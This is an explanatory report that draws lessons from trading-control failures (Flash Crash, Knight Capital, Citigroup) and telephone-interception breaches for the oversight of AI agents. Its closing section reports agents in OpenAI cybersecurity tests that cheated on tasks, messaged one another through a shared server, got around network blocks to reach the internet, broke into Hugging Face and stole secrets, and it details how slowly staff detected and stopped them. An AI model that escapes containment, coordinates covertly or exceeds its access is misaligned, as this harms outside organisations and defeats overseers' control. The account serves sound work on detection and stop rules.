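For decades, brokers and investment funds have used software to place orders without human approval, and regulators have published minute-by-minute accounts of several failures. The programs involved followed fixed instructions and were not AI agents, but they could do serious damage before anyone understood what was happening.

### From the broker's check to the fine

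The fastest check happens at the broker, the firm that sends orders to an exchange. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which penalised the broker Knight Capital, sets out the main duties. A broker must set limits in advance for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and its controls must block orders that would exceed them. The controls must also catch likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an absurd price or size. If a customer has a limit of $10 million and has already committed $9.5 million, the software should refuse a further order for $1 million.

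Exchanges run their own checks on prices. For most of the day, US exchanges don't allow trades in large companies' shares at prices more than 5% above or below their average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index usually halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes. These limits work within seconds, but a halt also stops trading by people who had nothing to do with the error.

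Surveillance is slower. Exchanges, brokers and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, use software to search orders and trades for suspicious patterns, and staff then review the alerts. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders from across the US market, has each day's records by the next morning. Investigations and fines typically come a year or more after the event.

### The Flash Crash: minutes to happen, years to prosecute

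On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Times in the table are US Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund's program starts selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures (contracts that follow the S&P 500) |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds, after which futures prices start to recover |
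| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, some to a penny, before most recover |
| After the close | Exchanges agree to cancel more than 20,000 trades |
| 30 September 2010 | The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, publish their joint findings |
| 21 April 2015 | US authorities announce charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London |
| November 2016 | Sarao pleads guilty to wire fraud and spoofing |

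According to the regulators' joint findings, the fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

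The five-second pause stopped the fall in futures by giving buyers time to return, even though nobody yet knew what had caused the fall. A halt triggered by unusual results could work the same way for AI agents, if someone can define "unusual" as clearly as a price fall.

The exchanges also undid some of the damage by cancelling trades at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. An investor who had sold at a tenth of the earlier price got the shares back, but one who had sold at half did not. No equivalent rule covers most agent actions, such as sending an email.

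### Why manipulation takes longer to find

Sarao's offence, spoofing, is hard to detect in real time. A spoofer places large orders to sell, intending to cancel them before anyone buys. Other traders see what looks like a rush to sell and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the large orders.

These orders would pass a broker's automatic check. Each could be within the trader's limit and at a sensible price, and traders legally cancel orders all the time. Someone who places a large sell order, buys a small amount and then cancels the sell order may have changed their mind. If this happens 300 times in a month, and the cancelled order is always on the opposite side from the completed trade, that explanation is hard to believe. The CFTC alleged in its complaint against Sarao that he modified or replaced one set of large sell orders more than 19,000 times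 on the day of the crash.

The joint findings of 2010 focused on the fund's large sale. Sarao's role became public only when he was charged nearly five years later, and how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed. By the time of the charges, authorities could only penalize that day's conduct, but earlier detection could have prevented some of his later spoofing. Similarly, if an agent makes biased hiring decisions, a later analysis can still protect next month's applicants.

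There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many surveillance alerts prove useful. Most are probably false alarms, because honest orders vastly outnumber manipulative ones. Reviewing alerts costs money and rarely benefits the firm directly, so regulators also penalise firms that don't check for abuse. In 2022 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup's London trading company £12.6 million for significant gaps in its surveillance for market abuse. The FCA also runs its own surveillance, but relies on firms to detect some of the abuse.

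### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Manipulation is harder to spot when a trader uses several brokers or exchanges, since each sees only part of the pattern. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) combines their records. According to the SEC (2026), it tracks each order in US-listed shares and options from when the customer places it, through every change and routing step, to its execution or cancellation. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to create the CAT, and it approved their plan in 2016.

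Brokers and exchanges have until 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day to report orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). If a program goes wrong when the market opens at 9:30 a.m., the record of its first order may arrive more than 22 hours later. The CAT can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but it cannot stop an order. Regulators developed it in response to the Flash Crash, but it omits the futures market, where that crash began.

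The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows how expensive it can be to combine many companies' logs. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Orders Operating Cost Cuts to CAT* (2025) reports that the expected annual cost rose from $55 million in 2016 to more than $248 million by late 2024. Building the system had cost over $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025 but put its ruling on hold. The SEC approved a revised funding model in March 2026.

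In March 2026 the SEC approved a cost-saving amendment under which the CAT deletes data older than three years, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). Sarao was charged almost five years after the crash. In a similar case involving shares, the early records would be gone unless investigators had saved them or brokers still had their own copies.

Privacy has been as contentious as cost. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The group worries about warrantless government surveillance and foreign hackers. In 2026 the SEC permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the CAT. A leak of sensitive data at the SEC also intensified calls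 to remove ordinary investors' identifiers.

A regulator may be able to find patterns in trading without knowing customers' names. If each customer had their own code and used it at every broker, software could link that customer's orders, and the regulator could ask the broker for a name only when something looked wrong. Identifiers for AI agents could work in a similar way, though someone would have to issue them and keep the list of owners secure.

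On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that now share responsibility for it. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. Randall reports that the SEC aims to save more than $100 million a year. *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry group SIFMA, blames the current structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, and the existing system remains in place for now.

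The proposal also requires most firms' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so the records could show two orders placed milliseconds apart in the wrong sequence. Investigators who combine logs from an agent, its developer and its bank would have the same problem.

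### Knight Capital: staff noticed but could not stop it

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it installed software incorrectly. The sequence below comes from the SEC's order, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs new code in stages. A technician misses one of eight servers, and no one checks the work |
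| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error involving old code. It sends 97 emails before the market opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders it should not send. Senior staff see large positions building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff search for the cause while the system keeps trading. One attempted fix spreads the fault to the other seven servers |
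| About 10:15 | The orders stop, after 4 million trades in 154 stocks |
| 16 October 2013 | The SEC announces a $12 million penalty |

The eighth server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code split large orders into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the old code again. The new software reused the switch that had once activated the old code, so 212 customer orders triggered the old code on the eighth server, with no working counter to stop it.

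Knight could have prevented the loss by acting on the 97 emails, which included the name of the faulty code and began arriving 89 minutes before the market opened. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff saw the unusual positions when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was spent on the response rather than on detection. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team therefore tried to diagnose and repair the system while it was still trading. A deployer could avoid this by deciding in advance that staff will stop an agent before looking for the cause.

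Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but the limit was not connected to any software that could block orders. Over 45 minutes, those positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

Knight's main risk screen was a weak substitute for such a block. It showed positions only after the trades and gave no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Its figures also became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

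Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, with no way of knowing that a faulty server was responsible.

Earlier reviews had missed the weakness. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which is unlikely to reveal a missing control. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault without asking more broadly how to stop erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the certificate should have confirmed that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was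 an unintentional drafting error.

### Citigroup: what the blocks stopped and the warnings did not

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own automated orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
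| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million as the number of units instead of the value in dollars, creating a basket worth $444 billion |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings. The trader overrides those that permit it, and hard blocks stop $248 billion of orders |
| 08:56:40 | The trading software starts work on the remaining orders and issues 284 alerts within six seconds |
| Within five minutes | An index of European shares falls just over 4% below its previous close |
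| 09:07 | The trader notices a wrong figure on a separate risk screen |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order. The software has sold $1.4 billion of shares |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk that took over the monitoring, then follows up four hours later |
| May 2024 | Two UK regulators announce fines totalling £61.6 million |

Citigroup's system had hard blocks, which no trader could override, on any single stock order above $2 billion and on orders of more than 200 million shares. These stopped 58 of the 349 orders in the basket, but the system had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident.

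The warnings that the trader could override were much less effective. The pop-up showed only 18 of the 711 warnings at a time, and the trader could dismiss them without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a reader would have had to pick out from 646 softer warnings. A final confirmation box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

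Missing data made the mistake harder to see. The trader checked the basket's value in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used minus one as the price and displayed −58,000,000, close to the figure the trader expected. Without a price, the warning about the basket's total value also lacked a figure. A hard rule to refuse any basket that the system could not value would have stopped the order, but it would also have delayed legitimate trades whenever the feed failed.

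After the trader clicked "OK", the trading software rejected seven more orders and began selling the remaining $189 billion. It was set to spread the sales over the day, which probably did much to limit the damage. Other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while they were executing. One control, which suspended trading in a stock after a large price move, was looser than it should have been. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

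Live monitoring by staff did not stop any of the sales. The desk that had taken over the monitoring received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff rang other trading desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. According to the PRA, the second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only eight. The trader found the error about ten minutes after the selling began and took more than three minutes to cancel the order.

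Blocking an order can also lead to a new error, as happened in a smaller incident in 2018. A Citigroup client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted one part before the close. They noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The PRA notes that the monitoring system did not link the two orders or rank alerts by importance. Staff could make the same mistake if they repair an agent's blocked task one step at a time.

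### What the fines came too late to do

Citigroup added a hard block on the value of London baskets within two weeks of the incident, two years before regulators fined it. The fines could not have prompted that change, though Citigroup may have expected regulators to act. They could mainly influence other firms and how Citigroup managed its remaining weaknesses.

Rule 15c3-5 allows the SEC to penalise weak controls before anyone suffers a loss. But the SEC acted against Knight only after the firm's 2012 loss, although it found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since July 2011. The PRA had given Citigroup repeated feedback about its trading controls since 2018, and Citigroup had fixed many of the problems. But according to 11KBW (2024), the Citigroup case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Under Becker's model, regular inspections with smaller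 fines could have given both firms a reason to act earlier.

A larger fine would probably have made little difference at Knight. The firm already stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a trading error, far more than the $12 million it eventually paid in penalties, but it apparently did not understand the danger. A specific requirement, such as connecting every position limit to a check that blocks orders, would have been more useful than a stronger incentive. Rule 15c3-5 already came close to requiring this, so an inspector could have looked for it.

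Knight's experience did not make every broker careful. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes another firm that set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". According to the SEC, the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. These began after Knight's widely reported loss and continued after Knight was fined. One firm's case can't show how the rest of the industry responded, and official cases in general provide little evidence of how often the checks succeed, because when software refuses a mistaken order, there is usually no loss to investigate and no public record.

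### What financial regulators say about AI agents

Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent chose them. A broker that lets an agent trade must therefore check the agent's orders before they reach the market. These checks protect against oversized orders, but they do not test whether the agent's trading strategy is sensible or honest.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, includes a new section on generative AI. Rhodes and Kang describe it as the first time FINRA has set out considerations for supervising, testing and monitoring agents and keeping records of their work. According to a legal analysis they cite, the focus is shifting from what AI systems write to what they do. The considerations do not specify how quickly a firm must be able to stop an agent, although Knight's failure was that it did not stop its trading system quickly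 enough.

In the UK, the FCA's Mills Review (2026) examined the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. As Reed and colleagues quote it, the review warns that AI decisions may have results for which the regulator cannot identify a responsible party, and questions whether the people who are supposed to be responsible can exercise "meaningful human control". This matters particularly in the UK because financial regulation there makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business. If no manager could have foreseen or stopped an agent's action, it may be hard to justify penalising one of them personally, though the regulator can still fine the firm.

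The review also proposes AI-enabled supervision, in which the regulator would use AI in its own oversight. This could help most in detecting patterns such as spoofing or unfair treatment of customers, which involve too much data for people to read. It would help much less with sudden errors if firms sent their data the next morning, as they do for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Even with live data, someone would need the authority to stop the agent and a quick way to do it. Citigroup's software flagged the oversized orders within seconds, but the selling continued for almost 14 minutes.

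### Where the comparison fails

One advantage financial markets have over most uses of AI agents is that orders follow standard formats, with a named security, a quantity and usually a price. A regulator can therefore require every broker to block orders above a set limit, and software can apply that limit whatever the reason for the trade. Outside finance, an agent might send an email, change a program or fill in a web form, and no single number measures how dangerous these actions are.

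An exchange also knows which registered firm submitted each order, and that firm has to follow the exchange's rules and can lose its access. Website operators often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent, let alone who runs it.

An exchange can halt trading in a share for everyone at once, and exchanges in the same country can coordinate their halts so that traders can't continue elsewhere. An agent that sends emails, edits files and uses dozens of websites has no equivalent central point where it can be stopped, and its deployer may not know which other agents it has started.

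Payments are the closest match to trading orders among an ordinary firm's agent's tasks. A bank transfer has a standard format and a known account holder, so the wholesaler's bank could apply something close to Rule 15c3-5, with limits on each payment and on the day's total. Without the daily limit, an agent could avoid a check on single payments above €5,000 by splitting a fraudulent €80,000 payment into twenty payments of €4,000.

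## Telephone interception: standing access, court orders and break-ins

The Consolidated Audit Trail collects every order from every trader, whether or not anyone suspects them. Telephone companies in the US and Europe, by contrast, must always be able to tap a customer's line but may do so only with legal authority, normally for a named person and a set period. A law could give regulators the same kind of access to the logs of AI agents, always available but rarely used. Such access carries a risk, because intruders have broken into telephone interception systems built for the police.

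### Building the tap before anyone needs it

The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires carriers to design their networks in advance so that calls can be intercepted. A carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls, exclude everyone else's, and deliver them to a place the police choose. It must also be able to supply data about each call, such as the number dialled, during the call or immediately afterwards. Police can't dictate how a carrier designs its network, and a carrier needn't decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. CALEA also excludes "information services" such as stored email, so extending it to an AI agent's logs would probably require a new law.

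A carrier can activate a tap on its premises only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and one of its employees must take part.

The European standards body ETSI describes what happens next in *TS 101 671* (2010). The order specifies whose communications the police may intercept, when the tap starts and stops, which agency receives the results, and whether that agency gets the content of calls or only the data about them. The agency sends the order to the telephone operator, on paper or electronically, and the operator's staff enter the commands into the switch, the computer that connects calls. The police have no direct access to the switch, and only the operator can start, change or end a tap.

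The results then travel through a handover interface with separate channels for paperwork (such as the order), data about calls, and the content of calls. The operator and the agency agree on a code for each tap and use it in place of the target's number, so fewer people learn who the target is. If two agencies tap the same person, each has its own code.

For the wholesaler, an equivalent order might cover invoice agent 3's payments and approvals, but not emails, for the first two weeks of March. The wholesaler's staff would extract those entries without giving the regulator a login to the firm's systems. The order could also cover future activity. An active phone tap is a live feed, and under ETSI's standard, operators must send call data immediately. Similarly, a regulator that already suspected an agent could watch it live for a month without receiving anything from other firms.

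### A daily fine that starts late

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply with CALEA. The fine starts only after the court has ordered the carrier to comply, and the court must consider the carrier's ability to pay and its good faith. The court can issue that order only if the police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable.

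A carrier that ignores its duties for five years and complies on the day of the order therefore pays nothing under this provision. If it takes another 100 days to comply, it pays at most $1 million. This penalty may be enough to make carriers build the tap, because the police notice the failure as soon as they arrive with a warrant that the carrier can't carry out. The penalty is a much weaker reason to keep the tap secure, since a carrier can neglect security for years before anyone finds out.

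### Why the EU's blanket retention law fell

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 worked more like the Consolidated Audit Trail. It made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years so that authorities could use them to investigate serious crime. The records showed who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said.

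In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid. The Court accepted that the records were valuable to investigators, but found that the directive interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. The directive covered almost everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime and those bound by professional secrecy. Authorities could obtain the records without first getting approval from a court or another independent body. The minimum retention period was the same for every kind of record, regardless of its likely usefulness. Companies could weigh the cost when deciding how well to protect the records, and the directive did not require them to keep the records in the EU or ensure that the records were destroyed when the retention period ended.

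The Court treated storing the records as an interference with privacy in itself, and official access to them as a further interference. A regulator that collected every agent's logs could therefore not fully answer the privacy objection by promising to open them only when necessary.

Later rulings allowed some retention. In a 2016 case about Swedish and British laws, the Court also rejected general retention under national law, but allowed countries to require targeted retention to fight serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net and others* (2020), it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to its national security.

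These cases concerned private communications, but much of what an agent records is different. The wholesaler's log of payments resembles the accounts firms already have to keep, so a duty to keep it would probably be easier to defend. A customer service agent's log is more sensitive because it contains whole conversations. The Court held that the 2006 directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it excluded the content of communications, and a duty to store full conversations would lack even that defence.

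### Athens: seven months of tapped calls

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed software in Vodafone Greece's switches. The software misused the switches' interception function to copy the calls of about 100 customers to phones that the intruders controlled. The victims included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and members of civil rights groups, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis in *The Athens Affair*. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the number of victims at 106. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders heard.

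Vodafone found the tapping by accident. On 24 January 2005, a switch reported that some text messages had not arrived. Vodafone asked Ericsson, which made the switches, to investigate what seemed to be an ordinary fault. Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March, 39 days after the first error and seven months after the intruders had installed it. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Steven Bellovin concludes that everyone who designs or runs a system should care about logs, including those not created for security.

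Vodafone had received the interception function in a 2003 software upgrade, but it hadn't bought the program that staff normally use to set up taps. That program keeps a list of requested taps, which an auditor can compare with the taps actually running, so Vodafone lacked one of the main controls on interception. The intruders had hidden their work well, so an audit might have missed it anyway.

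Investigators never established who was responsible, partly because much of the evidence disappeared.

| Evidence | What happened to it | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The switches' transaction logs | Vodafone kept them for five days, because billing data needed the space | When and how someone installed the software |
| Access logs on two of three servers | An upgrade in July 2005 wiped them, and Vodafone had no backups, contrary to its own policy | Who had connected to the system |
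| Visitor books | Vodafone destroyed them when a six-month retention period ended | Who was in the building when someone altered the software |
| The intruders' phones | Vodafone disabled the software within days, which probably alerted the intruders | Where the listeners were |

In the last row, disabling the software protected the victims' future calls, but leaving it running might have led the police to the intruders. With an AI agent, the deployer can usually avoid this choice by stopping the agent and keeping a copy of its logs and settings, although an outside attacker directing the agent would still notice that it had stopped.

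In December 2006, 21 months after Vodafone removed the software, the Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million, or about €700,000 for each tapped customer. The digital rights network EDRi reports that the fine was for obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software, while The Independent reports a finding that Vodafone had not protected its network adequately. Vodafone said it would challenge the decision.

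Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that blaming operators encourages them to hide incidents, much as Reed and colleagues expect AI deployers to avoid collecting evidence against themselves. This objection is persuasive when a regulator fines a firm for having been hacked. But a fine for concealing the break-in or losing the records encourages the firm to report early and keep its logs, because doing so avoids the fine. Prevelakis and Spinellis would rather authorities monitored telephone companies closely before incidents occur, as they do with airlines.

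### Salt Typhoon and the duty to secure the network

In September 2024, it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors, had broken into at least eight US communications companies. *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes a spying campaign that affected dozens of countries. US officials said the intruders could locate millions of people and record phone calls at will. The FBI confirmed the intruders had copied some information from the systems that carriers use for police wiretaps. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its spies the police were watching.

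How long the intruders had been inside before the disclosure is less clear than in the Athens case. Critics in Congress complained that the carriers had failed to detect them. Removing them was also slow, and in May 2025, about eight months after the disclosure, the FBI was still waiting for a sign that they were completely out. The intruders had relied on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so ordinary maintenance would have made their work harder.

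In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed that a wider group of communications companies adopt plans for managing security risks.

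The FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal in November 2025. The new majority argued that CALEA's security clause covers wiretaps within a certain part of the network and gives the FCC no power over how carriers run the rest. It also argued that cooperation worked better than uniform rules, citing carriers' promises to fix known flaws faster, review who has access and share more information about threats. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with two other industry groups, welcomed the 2–1 vote and called the January ruling counterproductive. Gomez (2025) objected in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that Salt Typhoon had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses.

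The majority's legal argument has some support in the text of CALEA, which refers to interception within a carrier's "switching premises". But the January ruling was more realistic about security, because an intruder can reach a well-protected switch through a poorly protected office computer. The evidence for cooperation was also weak. The November order lists what carriers promised or said they had done, some of it only "where practical", but doesn't measure whether break-ins have become harder. Carriers must still file their wiretap security policies with the FCC, though filing a policy doesn't show that anyone follows it.

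### What a store of agent logs would expose

After the Athens case, the security researcher Matt Blaze argued that built-in interception systems become attractive targets (Spinellis, *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*). A central store of agent logs would be at least as attractive. The wholesaler's log alone contains supplier prices, bank details and staff emails. A clinic's log might contain patients' questions, and a law firm's its clients' plans. Someone who stole thousands of firms' logs could also work out which agents pay invoices without approval, and below what amount.

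Giving a regulator a copy of firms' logs adds to the risk of exposure, even if the copy is stored more securely, because firms still need their own logs. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 3% chance a year of losing their logs to an intruder, so that 30 firms a year are exposed on average. If the regulator also holds a copy of everything in a store three times as secure, there is a 1% chance a year that all 1,000 are exposed at once. That adds an average of ten firms a year, which raises the expected exposure by about a third.

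Regulators could get information about agents in three ways, with different risks.

| Design | When the regulator can notice a problem | What a break-in at the regulator exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous feed of all logs | Within minutes, if someone or some program recognises it | Every firm's secrets | Too much data and too many false alarms |
| Firm keeps the logs, regulator gets access on legal order | After someone has become suspicious | Logs from current and past investigations | The firm may lose or delete its logs |
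| Summary statistics | At the next report, if the problem changes the totals | Little about any one person or payment | One bad action disappears in the totals |

Athens shows how badly the second design can go wrong if the law doesn't require firms to keep records. A minimum retention period would help, as would a power to order a firm to preserve everything as soon as an investigation begins. Firms could also send the regulator a hash, a short string computed from their latest log entry, every evening. In a log like the one Rhodes and Kang propose, that hash would reveal any later change to the day's records. An intruder who stole the hashes from the regulator would learn almost nothing. The hashes couldn't restore a deleted log, but they would prove that it had existed, and a court could hold its absence against the firm.

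Statistics also need checking, because each firm calculates its own. A regulator could adapt the random re-checks used in the Gujarat audit experiment by ordering the full logs of a few randomly chosen firms each year and recalculating their totals.

### The argument for watching all the time

People who favour continuous access reply that a legal order helps only once someone suspects a problem. The Greek case supports them, because nobody suspected anything for more than five months, and the tapping was discovered only because the intruders' own update stopped some text messages from arriving. Prevelakis and Spinellis write that Vodafone and Ericsson already had enough information to find it much earlier. For example, an analysis of call records might have shown that calls to the tapped customers coincided with calls to a small group of unknown phones. Telephone companies already ran similar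 analyses to study customer trends.

However, Vodafone could have done that analysis itself, without sending its customers' call records to a regulator. The case supports continuous analysis more strongly than a continuous feed to the regulator. A feed is more useful when a firm is unwilling to check its own records, or when no single firm can see the pattern. If 200 wholesalers each pay one fraudulent invoice to the same account, each sees only a single payment to a new supplier. A regulator with all their logs could spot the connection after the first few payments, though the bank that holds the account might notice sooner.

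Statistics can also provide the suspicion required for a legal order. If the wholesaler's weekly report shows that payments to new accounts have risen from 20 to 200, the regulator has reason to request the logs. The first payments have probably gone by then, but an order could still protect later victims, and could give the regulator a temporary live feed from that one agent, much like a wiretap. A week's delay matters much less for slow harms such as biased hiring.

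None of the three designs would normally stop the first fraudulent payment. Even with a live feed, the regulator would have to recognise the payment as wrong and halt it within seconds, and it knows less about the wholesaler's suppliers than the wholesaler does. A permanent feed is easiest to justify for agents that could cause very large harm across many firms, such as those that trade shares. The feed could be limited to the amount, the time, the type of action and a coded identifier for the agent, which might be enough to reveal a dangerous pattern. The emails and conversations could stay with the firm until a court ordered their release.

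## AI incident reports: who noticed, how fast, and what stopped the agent

The public learned between July and September 2026 that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. The published accounts give enough detail to work out who noticed each intrusion, how long that took and, in most cases, what stopped the agent.

Almost all of these agents were running in the developers' own tests or training, usually without the safeguards that apply to customers, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent breaks into something. They are better evidence about detection. A developer has detailed records of its own tests, a security team, and full control over whether a test continues, so if its detection is slow, the wholesaler's is unlikely to be faster.

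### OpenAI and Hugging Face: six weeks of warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in an environment with no direct internet access but could fetch software from a shared internal server. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks often looked for ways to cheat. They used the server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

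The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did anyone stop the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the server | No |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. An internal team sees an agent using the messages and going online without permission | No |
| 27 June | Security software raises an alert, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run | No. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
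| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it | Yes. Staff take the server offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | |
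| 19 July | Security software alerts OpenAI to an attack on its own systems | Yes, after five and a half hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

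OpenAI learned of the breach nine days after its agents first got in and, according to Fortune (2026), a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running a command on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines, so even a team that noticed within half a day would have had almost no time left to respond.

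### Would a rule have forced a stop?

These dates suggest that OpenAI had plenty of signals but no rule that forced anyone to act on them. The alert of 27 June is the strongest evidence for this. Staff worked out that agents in a test were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They still let the test continue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

However, stopping that run would not by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in came from new runs that began on 7 July. OpenAI had already made a serious attempt to stop the problem on 5 July, when staff shut down the server and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they also blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't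 yet understood that the agents were coordinating with each other. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its 2011 trading error. A rule that forces a stop also has to specify what staff must find out before they restart.

A rule triggered by alerts would also have done nothing during the breach, since OpenAI's chronology contains no alert between the restart and 19 July. On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to go online, and the agent found another way. An alert about the blocked attempt, a near miss, would have reached staff more than a day before the first entry into Hugging Face.

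The clearest case of a slow response was on 19 July. Security software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In the meantime, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these belonged to the security software.

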